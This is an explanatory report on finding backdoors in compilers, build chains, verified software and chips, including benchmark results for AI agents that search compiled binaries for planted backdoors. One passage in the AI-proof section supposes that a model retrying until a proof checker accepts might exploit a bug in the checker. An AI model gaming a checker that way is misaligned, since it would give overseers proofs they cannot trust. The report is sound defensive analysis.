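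Karger and Schell report that their compiler scenario was the basis for a requirement in the highest class of the Orange Book, an older Defense Department standard. Developers had to build new versions of a system with a compiler kept under strict configuration control. This makes it hard to tamper with the compiler later, but if the compiler was already corrupted when it arrived, configuration control would preserve the corruption.

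### Infections that compilers have spread

No one is publicly known to have used Thompson's full attack against real victims, but malware has spread through compilers. In 2009, according to Wheeler, researchers discovered Win32.Induc, a virus that altered installations of the compiler for the Delphi programming language. Every program an infected installation compiled carried the virus and could infect the next developer who ran it. In 2015, XcodeGhost spread through doctored copies of Xcode, Apple's toolkit for writing apps, which developers had downloaded from unofficial sites. Some of the apps they built with these copies reached Apple's App Store containing extra code.

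In both cases, as in Thompson's, developers wrote clean source code but shipped contaminated programs, and no review of their source could have revealed the contamination. Induc and XcodeGhost affected particular installations, so a developer could have found them by comparing the installed files with the vendor's originals and removed them by reinstalling from a clean copy. Thompson's attack is in the vendor's original and survives when the vendor rebuilds the compiler from source. An inspector needs DDC only for attacks like Thompson's.

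### Reading the binary instead

A buyer without the source code can't use DDC and has to examine the binary. Wheeler considers this impractical for industrial compilers, which are huge and change constantly. The disassembler, the program that turns a binary into readable instructions, can also be tampered with. Wheeler reports that Thompson's demonstration did this, and Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) adds that the victims noticed nothing even when they used the disassembler. The code that Cox published alters only the login program and the compiler, so the disassembler tampering must have been in a different version. An inspector could avoid this problem by using a disassembler from an unrelated source.

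AI models have reduced the labour this work requires. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, now uses a model to examine newly submitted files. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that on one day in October 2025 the model analysed 9,981 Apple binaries and found several pieces of malware that no antivirus program had flagged. This is the company's own account, it concerns ordinary malware, and it can't show how much malware the model missed.

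The most direct evidence on planted backdoors comes from BinaryAudit, a benchmark by the software company Quesma, described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, including a web server and a DNS server. They gave AI agents the compiled programs and standard reverse-engineering tools, but no source code or function names. In most tasks, the agent had to say whether there was a backdoor and give the address of the function containing it. The researchers made little effort to hide the backdoors, and say a skilled human analyst could find them fairly easily.

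The best model in the February 2026 report, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. In one case, Opus 4.6 found the exact instruction that ran an attacker's commands, but treated it as part of the server's normal script handling and did not check where the commands came from.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives later results for 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also detected 49% of the backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. If 1 program in 100 had a backdoor, only about 1 in 35 of the programs it flagged would contain one, and a clean result would lower the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 160. A version of GPT-5.2 detected 46% and raised no false alarms. That is much more useful, but the benchmark has just 33 tasks, far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, which Grabowski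 and colleagues think a practical tool needs.

These scores will soon be out of date. A model from March 2025 scored 21%, less than half the score of the best model eleven months later, and the published table stops at models from early 2026. Newer models may well find most backdoors of this kind.

A corrupted compiler would be a harder target than anything in the benchmark. In one successful search, a model found that a web server's library could run shell commands, which led it to the backdoor. A compiler normally reads source code and writes out instructions, and Thompson's attack made it do the same with slightly different text. The attack added 2,194 bytes to his compiler, about a fifth of its original size. In a 40-megabyte program, the same addition would be about one byte in 18,000.

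Attackers can use the same models. Wheeler observed that someone planting malicious code can keep revising it and retesting it with the available analysis tools until the tools no longer detect it. This works just as well with an AI model that anyone can rent. Grabowski and colleagues expect defenders to respond with private models, which would prevent attackers from testing their code against them beforehand. The Air Force similarly prevents such testing by keeping its analysts' methods from developers.

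## Can software be built from a base small enough to inspect?

DDC can show that a compiler's binary matches its source code. But a finished program also depends on the linker, dozens of smaller build tools, and whoever controls the machine that runs them. Outsiders can check a vendor's binary against their own if the build is reproducible, meaning it produces the same binary, bit for bit, whoever runs it. They can also make their own copies of the tools from source if the build is bootstrappable, meaning it starts from a binary seed small enough for a person to read. Much of the public work on both comes from people who maintain free versions of Linux.

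### Why honest builds differ

If two people compile the same source on different machines, the results often differ for mundane reasons. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, ranks timestamps far ahead of any other cause, followed by build paths, the names of the folders in which the compiler worked. *They don't care about this* (2026) explains that many C programs insert the date of compilation, and that archive files record when each file last changed and who owned it. File systems may also list the same files in a different order, so a tool packs them differently.

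Some builds copy the number of processor cores or the Linux kernel version into their output. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) found an embedded date in 14.8% of 86,317 packages with recorded differences between builds. Together, their automatic rules explained differences in only 19.7% of the packages, so a person would have to examine the rest.

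Most of the fixes are simple. Developers remove the date or make every tool use an agreed date, sort files before packing them, and record the build environment so that others can recreate it. The program diffoscope shows where two binaries differ, and disorderfs makes the file system behave erratically to expose builds that depend on how it behaves. By May 2026, according to Levsen, contributors to the Linux distribution Debian had fixed 4,347 bugs of this kind.

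Harmless differences between binaries are worth removing because, as Levsen notes, there might be a backdoor among them. Some people accept a looser standard, semantic reproducibility, which requires only that two binaries behave identically. But identical behavior is far harder to check than whether two files match byte by byte.

### How much of Debian anyone can rebuild

The Reproducible Builds project (2026), which coordinates much of this work, aims to let several outside parties agree on whether anyone compromised a build. For Debian, a public service takes each package that users download and tries to rebuild it from the recorded source and tools. In May 2026, Levsen reported that the rebuilt package matched the original for 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in "forky", the release in preparation, and 95.6% of those in "trixie", the current release. The rate for security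 updates to trixie was lower, at 82.7%, although only 15 source packages caused the failures.

Reproducible Builds runs a harsher test that varies the build environment. In June 2026, 95.4% of forky's packages passed it, 3.3% built but produced different output, and most of the rest failed to build.

As of November 2023, none of the largest Linux distributions required their packages to be reproducible, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025). Debian now requires this of some packages. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced for Debian's release team that it would block new packages from the next release if they fail to reproduce, and would also block updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

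Other collections are far behind. In *No Snake Oil* (2026), Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. According to the abstract reprinted by Reproducible Builds, two automated rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. When the researchers ignored differences that their rules classed as harmless, they accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source. An inspector who relies on such rules has to be sure that no attacker could hide anything in the ignored differences.

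### What agreement between builders proves

When builds from different machines match, that is good evidence that nobody tampered with one builder's machine. In the SolarWinds attack, an implant on the company's build system changed a source file during compilation, so the product no longer matched the repository. Rebuilding the repository's source elsewhere would have produced a different binary. Levsen asks other people to run rebuilders so that Debian's users don't have to trust him alone.

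Matching results from independent builds don't show that the source is free of backdoors. Whoever planted the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool, hid it in test files and build scripts that were included in the release. Anyone who rebuilt xz from those release files could have got the same backdoored library, bit for bit.

Agreement among builders does not help either if they all start from the same corrupted tools. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tampered with strip, one of roughly twenty prebuilt programs from which the NixOS distribution builds everything else. Strip removes unneeded information from finished programs, and the altered version passed its payload on to later copies of itself and to the programs it processed. A complete installer contained 3,791 programs that a user could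 start from the command line, and 3,790 of them printed the researchers' harmless marker. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip.

A second builder with the same starting files would have reproduced the implant exactly. Malka and colleagues point out that DDC would miss it too, because DDC changes only the compiler and not the other build tools. An inspector who ran the second compiler on a separate system with its own strip would have a better chance of detecting the implant. A more thorough remedy is to stop relying on prebuilt tools.

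### From 357 bytes to GCC

A Linux distribution needs a compiler to build its first compiler, so its maintainers traditionally start with binaries that someone built earlier. For the GNU Guix distribution, those binaries came to about 250 megabytes, which the Guix manual describes as next to impossible to inspect. The project reduced them in three stages. After the third, *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) announced that more than 22,000 packages traced back to a 357-byte program.

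The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments, and writes each pair as one byte. In its source, 39D3 encodes an instruction to compare two numbers inside the processor, and 7414 encodes a jump 20 bytes ahead if they are equal. The commented source matches the binary digit for digit, so the Guix developers are willing to count the seed itself as source code. One person can check all 357 bytes against a processor manual, though the work is tedious. The seed's size also makes it hard to hide much in it. The code that Thompson's attack added to his compiler was about six times as large as the whole seed.

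Each later tool makes the next one easier to write. The main steps in live-bootstrap, a separate project that uses the same early stages, appear in live-bootstrap's *parts.rst*:

| Program | Language of its source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | hexadecimal digits | turns digits into bytes |
| hex1 | hex0 | one-character labels, so nobody has to work out jump distances by hand |
| hex2 | hex1 | labels of any length |
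| M0 | hex2 | names for instructions |
| cc_x86 | M0 | compiles a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | that part of C | compiles more of C |
| Mes and MesCC | C and Scheme | a Scheme interpreter, and a C compiler that runs on it |
| tcc | C | compiles nearly all of C |
| GCC 4.0.4 | C | a full optimising compiler |
| GCC 4.7.4 | C | compiles C++ |
| GCC 10.4.0 | C++ | can compile GCC 13 |

The early programs, known as stage0, exist only for this purpose. MesCC cannot compile the standard version of tcc, so it compiles one with 27 patches. That version then recompiles itself three times to gain features such as decimal arithmetic. The chain goes through old versions of GCC because 4.7 was the last series written in C. Compiling later versions requires a C++ compiler.

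Much of the remaining work comes from files generated by other programs, such as the parsers and configuration scripts that ship with many packages. The *README.rst* of live-bootstrap bars these files, along with binaries and non-free software. To regenerate the parsers and scripts, the chain builds seven versions of Perl and eight of Python, each just new enough to build the next.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

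In January 2026, NixOS developers merged a bootstrap from the hex0 seed into their main package collection, which should remove the kind of prebuilt tool that Malka and colleagues attacked. A student had meanwhile built a complete NixOS system from live-bootstrap, as *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* describes. One user who tried it got a checksum mismatch, and learned only by asking that the file's checksum had changed when the student moved it to another website.

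By August, Zakaria (2026) had started from the 357 bytes and built clang 22.1.8, another large modern compiler, then used it to build two of Google's C++ libraries. In June, a developer reported in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that a similar project, shpack, reached GCC 16 in under half an hour. According to *bootstrapping journey*, StageX starts from 181 bytes.

Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but labour still is. In May 2026, one developer wrote in the NixOS (2026) chat logs that developers were having to give up bootstrapping Swift, Apple's programming language, from source. Another said that the Java maintainers had too few people to take on a bootstrap from source. live-bootstrap still builds only a 32-bit PC system, though that system can then build a 64-bit one.

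### What the seed leaves in place

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct and free of tampering for a security claim to hold. A full-source bootstrap removes the old compiler binaries from this base, so a backdoor like Thompson's can no longer pass unseen from one binary to the next, but the remaining base is still much larger than the 357-byte seed.

In the Guix announcement, Janneke admitted that a 25-megabyte program, about 73,000 times the size of the seed, still ran the first build steps. Guix also ran the whole chain on an existing Linux kernel, which could in principle alter any file as a tool wrote it. In NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a developer listed similar dependencies for NixOS: the hardware and firmware, a running Linux kernel, a working copy of the Nix build software, and the seed.

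live-bootstrap can do without the ready-made kernel and build software. It starts the PC with a tiny loader, also written in hex0, which compiles a minimal kernel that runs the early steps. The chain then builds Fiwix, a simple imitation of an old Linux kernel, and later Linux 4.14 itself. One participant in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) argued that any backdoor in the loader would have to fit into 512 bytes, provided that the computer used to prepare the disk couldn't secretly write more. The proviso matters because somebody still has to use another computer to put the source files on the disk, and live-bootstrap calls this an unsolved problem.

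All of this depends on the PC's firmware and processor, including the processor's microcode, and no choice of seed makes them easier to inspect.

Nobody has read all of the millions of lines of source code above the seed. One person could review the Mes interpreter, which is about 5,000 lines of simple C, but GCC and Linux are thousands of times larger. *Reviewing live-bootstrap* (2025) is a talk by someone who spent two years studying just the early stages, partly to help others review them. live-bootstrap compares files with known checksums, but a match shows only that a builder has the same old copy of Perl as everyone else, and that copy could still contain a backdoor.

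An attacker who wanted a backdoor to survive a bootstrap would therefore put it in source code. That is progress, because reviewers can search source code and compare it with older copies, but it gives no assurance about code they haven't examined.

### Small weapon programs

The Air Force's recompilation rule already calls for something close to a reproducible build. A small control program suits this rule well because it may run without an operating system or outside libraries. In that case, a competent team could reasonably insist on an exact match every time the program is recompiled. Debian can't yet require this across tens of thousands of packages.

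A bootstrap would give analysts a compiler binary that didn't come from the supplier. They could build GCC from the seed on an isolated PC and configure it to produce code for the weapon's processor. If the developer had used the same version and settings, an untampered build should match the supplier's, and a backdoor that only the supplier's compiler binary inserted would appear as a difference. The same chain could provide the independent second compiler that DDC needs. If the program could tolerate slower code and tcc supported its processor, analysts might stop at tcc and read tens of thousands of lines of compiler source instead of millions.

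Age is a practical problem because weapons stay in service for decades. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible, none older than 2018. According to the abstract in the July report from Reproducible Builds, 83% still built and 94% of those matched the originals, so about 78% were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. A weapons programme can avoid most of this by archiving every source file and tool on the day it certifies the software, then occasionally rebuilding from the archive to check that nothing is missing.

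### Tools that come without source

A closed-source compiler can give reproducible builds but not bootstrappable ones. If two customers compile the same program with the same version of the compiler and get identical output, that suggests nobody tampered with just one customer's copy, but every copy could still contain a backdoor. Even if the vendor handed over the source, analysts would need a way to compile it without the vendor's binary.

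Nobody outside the vendor can rebuild a commercial operating system supplied only as a binary. The vendor could detect an intruder on one of its machines by comparing builds from several of them, but this would not protect the customer from the vendor itself, or from an employee who could change the source. The Air Force makes the problem worse by exempting established real-time operating systems from source analysis.

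Chip design software is even harder to check. Two vendors' tools normally produce different netlists from the same design, so comparing them bit for bit is useless. Analysts can instead use an equivalence checker, a program that tries to prove that two descriptions of a circuit always give the same outputs. If one vendor supplies both the checker and the design tool, it could compromise both. Using a rival's checker makes that less likely, but if that checker also comes only as a binary, analysts have to trust it as well.

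## What do formally verified compilers and kernels guarantee?

A bootstrap from a tiny seed leaves reviewers with millions of lines of source code to read, any of which could contain a backdoor. Formal verification replaces some of this reading with a mathematical proof. Engineers write down precisely what a program should do and prove that it does so, and a computer checks every step. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof concerns one program that was written with a proof in mind. The best-known examples are the compilers CompCert and CakeML and the operating system kernel seL4.

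### How a proof deals with a secret trigger

For example, a routine might be required to switch on an arming flag only after it receives an authentic command. Its specification could state that if the flag is on when the routine ends, the command was authentic. The proof must cover every branch of the code for an arbitrary command x. If someone has added a branch that switches the flag on when x equals a secret 64-bit number, an engineer would have to show that this number is an authentic command. It isn't, so the proof fails without anyone having to guess the number, which a black-box tester might need 585 years to find.

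Hiding the number behind a cryptographic hash can defeat a tool that searches for triggers, but it doesn't help the attacker against a buyer who requires a proof. If nobody can prove that the extra branch is harmless, the buyer can reject the program.

Engineers write such proofs in a program called a proof assistant. In Coq (now Rocq), they build the proof with commands called tactics, and a separate component, the kernel, checks the result. As long as the kernel works, a faulty or even malicious tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted, so the buyer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

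Coq's kernel, which checks CompCert's proof, can itself have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite a finding that Coq has had about one critical bug a year. One former bug let users prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's designers exploited such a bug by accident, and assume they wouldn't do it deliberately. A buyer looking for sabotage can't assume that of a supplier, and should therefore recheck the proof with a current version of the checker, and preferably with an independent one too.

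Even a flawless proof depends on things outside it. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, lists the formal models of components such as the processor, components without a model, such as the linker, and the proof-checking tools. The specification must also express what the buyer wants. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns on its page *The Proof* that a formal proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may not be what they meant.

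### CompCert's theorem and its gaps

CompCert translates most of the C language into assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. Its theorem guarantees that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source, provided that CompCert compiles the program successfully and the program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined. A compiler that satisfied this theorem could not add a second password to a login program the way Thompson's compiler did.

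The condition about undefined behaviour matters for backdoors because writing past the end of an array, which is how many attacks begin, is undefined in C. If a programmer plants a deniable backdoor by leaving out a length check, the theorem does not apply to the input that triggers the backdoor.

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code despite its proof. The main items are:

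- Coq, the tool that converts CompCert's Coq code into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler and runtime;
- the formal definition of C, which has to match the English-language standard;
- several early stages that read the source text and turn it into CompCert's internal form;
- the last stage, which expands some instructions into several simpler ones and prints the assembly code;
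- the assembler and linker, which usually come from GCC or another conventional compiler;
- the conventions for calling code from other compilers, including the standard library;
- the processor, which must behave as CompCert's model of it does.

Every bug they found was in the unverified parts of CompCert. One affected a built-in routine for copying memory and made CompCert produce incorrect code, without warning, for four types of processor. In a version of CompCert for another processor, the printing stage wrote "and" instead of "nand", the opposite operation.

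An attacker who could alter CompCert would presumably target the same parts. A compromised OCaml compiler could also carry out Thompson's attack by adding a backdoor to CompCert's binary while leaving CompCert's source and proof clean. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, has a tool for some processors that checks the final binary against CompCert's output. This guards against a bad assembler or linker, but not against a corrupted copy of CompCert.

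### Six CPU-years of random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and described the results in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

Early versions of CompCert had errors in their unverified parts, but by early 2011 the version under development was the only compiler tested in which about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith found no wrong-code errors. In every other compiler tested, Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages, which are verified in CompCert.

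This is strong evidence that the proof prevents accidental errors, but poor evidence about backdoors. A compiler that misbehaved only when it recognised the Unix login program would almost certainly pass the same test, because random programs would not resemble the login program closely enough to trigger it. Confidence that CompCert's verified stages contain no such backdoor has to come from the proof.

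### Compiling a compiler inside a proof

Even after someone has proved a compiler's source code correct, it still has to be translated into a binary, and an ordinary compiler could corrupt it at that point. *Computational Logic* (2017) describes how the developers of CakeML avoided this. CakeML is a dialect of ML, a family of languages popular for writing proof assistants. Its developers proceeded roughly as follows:

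1. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function in the logic of HOL4, a proof assistant, and proved that its output always behaves as the source requires.
2. They wrote the same algorithm in CakeML, so that the compiler could take its own source as input.
3. They had HOL4 work out the function's value for that input by logical steps, much as one might prove that 12 × 12 = 144. The answer was a binary for ordinary PC processors.

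HOL4 thus produced both the binary and a proof that it implements the compiler correctly.

This binary can't have inherited a Thompson-style backdoor from an earlier CakeML compiler, because none was used to translate its source. The proof also shows that the source is a correct compiler, which diverse double-compiling can't show.

But HOL4 is itself an ML program that has to be compiled. According to *Metamath Zero* (2019), CakeML supported too little of ML to compile HOL4. CakeML's developers had built a simpler checker, Candle, that does run on CakeML, but it couldn't handle many of the techniques in CakeML's own proof. Even if CakeML could compile the checker of its own proof, that checker would still have to be trusted. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that someone could exploit a bug in a proof assistant to prove that the assistant has no bugs.

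A corrupted ML compiler could, in principle, make HOL4 accept a false theorem about a doctored binary. This would be much harder than Thompson's attack, because the malicious code would have to detect the CakeML compiler in the middle of a very long logical calculation and alter the result consistently. An inspector could make it even harder by repeating the calculation on a copy of HOL4 built with an unrelated ML compiler and comparing the resulting binaries.

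### seL4, from specification to binary

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware and controls what every other program can do, so a backdoor there is among the most serious kinds of software backdoor. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, announced the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel was correct. The kernel, also called seL4, is very small and had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code at the time.

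They described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does. A more detailed specification, which they generated from a Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the kernel's actual C code. For each pair of neighbouring levels, they proved refinement, meaning that the higher level allows everything the lower level can do. Refinement is useful against backdoors because it means the C code can't do anything the abstract specification doesn't permit.

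The 2009 proof assumed the compiler was correct. For some processors, the developers have since added automatic tools that check the kernel's binary against the C code. If GCC inserted a backdoor while compiling the kernel, this check should fail, and the inspector would not need GCC's source or a second compiler to detect the problem. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, as saying that his team preferred this approach to CompCert because CompCert uses a different logic and its assumptions about C might not match those in the seL4 proofs.

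The developers have also proved three security properties for some versions of the kernel. A program running on seL4 can't change data without authorisation (integrity), block other programs' access to resources (availability), or learn their information without permission (confidentiality). All three hold only if the system's builder sets up the permissions correctly, and the confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

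seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are outside the proof, as are some 1,200 lines of code that run at start-up. The hardware must work as its model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proof also assumes that devices such as network cards, which can often write directly to memory, either can't do so or behave properly. If one of them misbehaved, it could overwrite the kernel.

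Verified drivers would help here, though a correct driver can't guarantee that the device itself behaves as specified. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a language for writing such drivers. The language has a verified compiler that reuses the later stages of the CakeML compiler.

The seL4 developers report no functional defects in their roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, they report finding small defects in every category they had not verified, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

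Such a proof takes a great deal of skilled work, because people have to guide it by hand. Klein and colleagues designed the kernel to make this possible, for example by keeping device drivers out of it and running with interrupts mostly disabled. About 80% of what they proved concerned invariants, facts that must remain true whatever the kernel does. An invariant might be that every item in a list points back to the item before it. Each one has to be proved for the whole kernel, since any operation could break it.

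### The HACMS helicopter trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The two aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A professional attack team led by Draper Laboratory assessed them at the start and after each of three phases.

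The attackers had unusually good access. They received the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). They also attended design meetings (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). They compromised the original helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors involving third-party components.

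The engineers then put seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer, which handles outside communications. They rewrote critical functions in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and moved the camera software into a separate partition with its own copy of Linux. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code.

The attackers had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. They then got full control of the camera partition and could run any code there, but they couldn't break out of it. DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. Cofer and colleagues also simulated a supply-chain attack, in which hostile camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and the rebuilt system stopped it.

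Cofer and colleagues say the attackers found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises the "unprecedented level of security" but says that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles. One aircraft could leave the area meant to confine it because its specification didn't capture what the designers wanted. The attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its braking model was poor. Many aspects of communications security were out of scope, and people who weren't experts in the tools sometimes thought they had proved more than they had.

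HACMS is good evidence that a verified kernel can contain a hostile component. It did not test whether inspection can find backdoors, since the published accounts don't describe anyone planting one in the verified code, its specification, the compiler or the processor. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer isolated it from the outside world, but isolation would not stop a backdoor already in VxWorks from activating on, for example, a particular date.

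### Can AI make proofs cheaper?

AI models are well suited to writing proofs in that nobody has to trust the models, because the checker should reject a bad proof.

Several groups have tried using AI models to write proofs for the seL4 kernel. *PROMISE* (2026) tests models on 223 theorems from the kernel's proof library and counts a success only if the proof assistant can replay the whole proof. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) has a model write complete proofs for the project and explain each step. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a case in which two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 but misused one of the project's specialised proof commands, and still failed after several rounds of feedback from the checker.

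Newer models may already do better, but success on these theorems would not show that AI has made new verified systems cheaper to build, because people had already stated the theorems and built a library of supporting results. A team starting from scratch must also write the specification and work out the invariants. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) still listed specialist expertise, training and higher up-front costs among the drawbacks of formal methods, although the agency argues that later savings make up for them. Its PROVERS programme is developing tools to help ordinary engineers and reduce the work of repairing proofs after code changes.

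If proofs became easy to produce, the remaining human work would matter more. If a model writes the specification as well as the proof, someone has to read the specification closely enough to notice a harmful clause. A model that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might also find a bug in the checker, which makes independent rechecking more valuable.

### Backdoors that a valid proof allows

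A proof like seL4's can rule out behaviour that the specification doesn't permit, which no amount of testing can do. An attacker who knows this would try to put the backdoor in something the proof assumes is correct.

CompCert's proof takes the source program as given. If a programmer writes a login check that accepts a secret password, CompCert will translate it faithfully, and the theorem will still hold. Catching the secret password requires a separate proof that the program meets a specification with no such exception.

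The specification could be malicious too. A careful reader should notice a blatant exception, such as a secret number that bypasses authentication, but might miss a subtle one. The flaw in the HACMS braking model was apparently an honest mistake, but an attacker could have introduced it on purpose and denied it afterwards. A specification is usually much shorter and clearer than the code, so there is less to search, but no theorem can establish whether it leaves out something important.

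Every such proof also assumes that the processor behaves as modeled. If a hardware Trojan changes what an instruction does when triggered, the proof still holds for the model but no longer describes the machine. According to *Metamath Zero*, the CakeML developers have extended their proofs down to the design of an open-source processor that can run on a programmable chip. This covers errors and backdoors in the processor's design, but not circuits added to the programmable chip at the factory.

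### Use in nuclear systems

Verified compilation is now used in civil nuclear power. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a reactor safety system whose developers generate C code and compile it with CompCert. They use none of the compiler's unproven extensions, and Rocq rechecks CompCert's proof each time they build the compiler from source.

DARPA says it has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports plans for a demonstration on Reaper drones. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons, but that is weak evidence about what the weapon laboratories do, since a public case study would probably leave out such work.

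These methods would fit some of the Air Force's rules well. Small control programs are about the right size for a full proof. For a system that could run on seL4, the Air Force could ask for a proof that the kernel keeps programs separate in memory, instead of relying on an operating system's five years of sales. Analysts would still have to read the specification, review the unproved start-up and assembly code, and find another way to show that the chip matches its model.

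## What can imaging reveal about a chip's circuits?

Inspectors can check a finished chip by photographing its circuits and comparing the pictures with its design file. In the most detailed public trial, this exposed all the added circuitry and most of the altered circuitry. But some circuits with opposite functions look the same in the pictures, and the usual method destroys the chip.

### Standard cells and how to photograph them

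Engineers usually assemble a digital chip from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, rather than drawing it transistor by transistor. An inverter, for instance, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The foundry supplies a library of perhaps a few hundred types of cell, and design software arranges and connects the cells. Filler cells, which do no computing, occupy the gaps. The design firm then sends the foundry a layout file that records the type and position of every cell.

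The cells are at the bottom of the chip, under metal wiring that can have more than 15 layers. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds a picture from the electrons that come off it. Electrons don't travel far into a chip, so an inspector who started from the top would have to strip off the wiring layer by layer. Puschner and colleagues started from underneath instead. They milled the silicon down, etched it further with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells with the microscope. Bright dots in the pictures mark the vias, the vertical connections inside each cell. Most types of cell have their own pattern of dots.

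Software joined the pictures into one large image, corrected a slight distortion, and cut out each cell at the position given in the design file. It then looked for vias where the file had a filler cell, since vias there would suggest that someone had added a working cell. It compared each remaining cell with a reference picture of the same cell type and flagged any that looked different.

### Four chips and forty changes

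The trial covered four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). The first of the two teams made changes at random positions in the design files rather than the chips, so that each genuine chip would appear to contain four added cells and six swapped ones.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
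| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

All three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris affected 161 cells across the four chips and caused some of the false alarms, which cleaner preparation could presumably reduce.

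Microscope imaging took most of the time. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the trial, Walendy, e7p and Becker note that the imaging requires advanced laboratory equipment but the analysis runs on ordinary computers. The chips were also small. At the rate achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about five months to photograph a one-square-centimetre chip.

### Opposite cells that look the same

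The misses may have occurred because the 28 nm pictures were noisier, which a better microscope might fix, or because the cells themselves look too much alike. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out which.

They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then scored the similarity of two types by the share of vias that coincided. If two patterns have 16 vias between them and 12 of these line up, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1. To search for Trojans, they looked for cells that fitted another type's pattern clearly better than the pattern of the type they were supposed to be.

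This method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. It raised 30 false alarms on the 90 nm chip, 16 at 40 nm and 91 at 28 nm, but more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where bright blemishes in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues say they reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their table shows a reduction on only two. They recommend running both methods because the older one handles such blemishes better. Analysing the 28 nm chip took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of human work.

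They also compared all pairs of cell types with the same width but different functions. In the 28 nm library, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one such pair, and the closest match in the 65 nm library scored 0.97.

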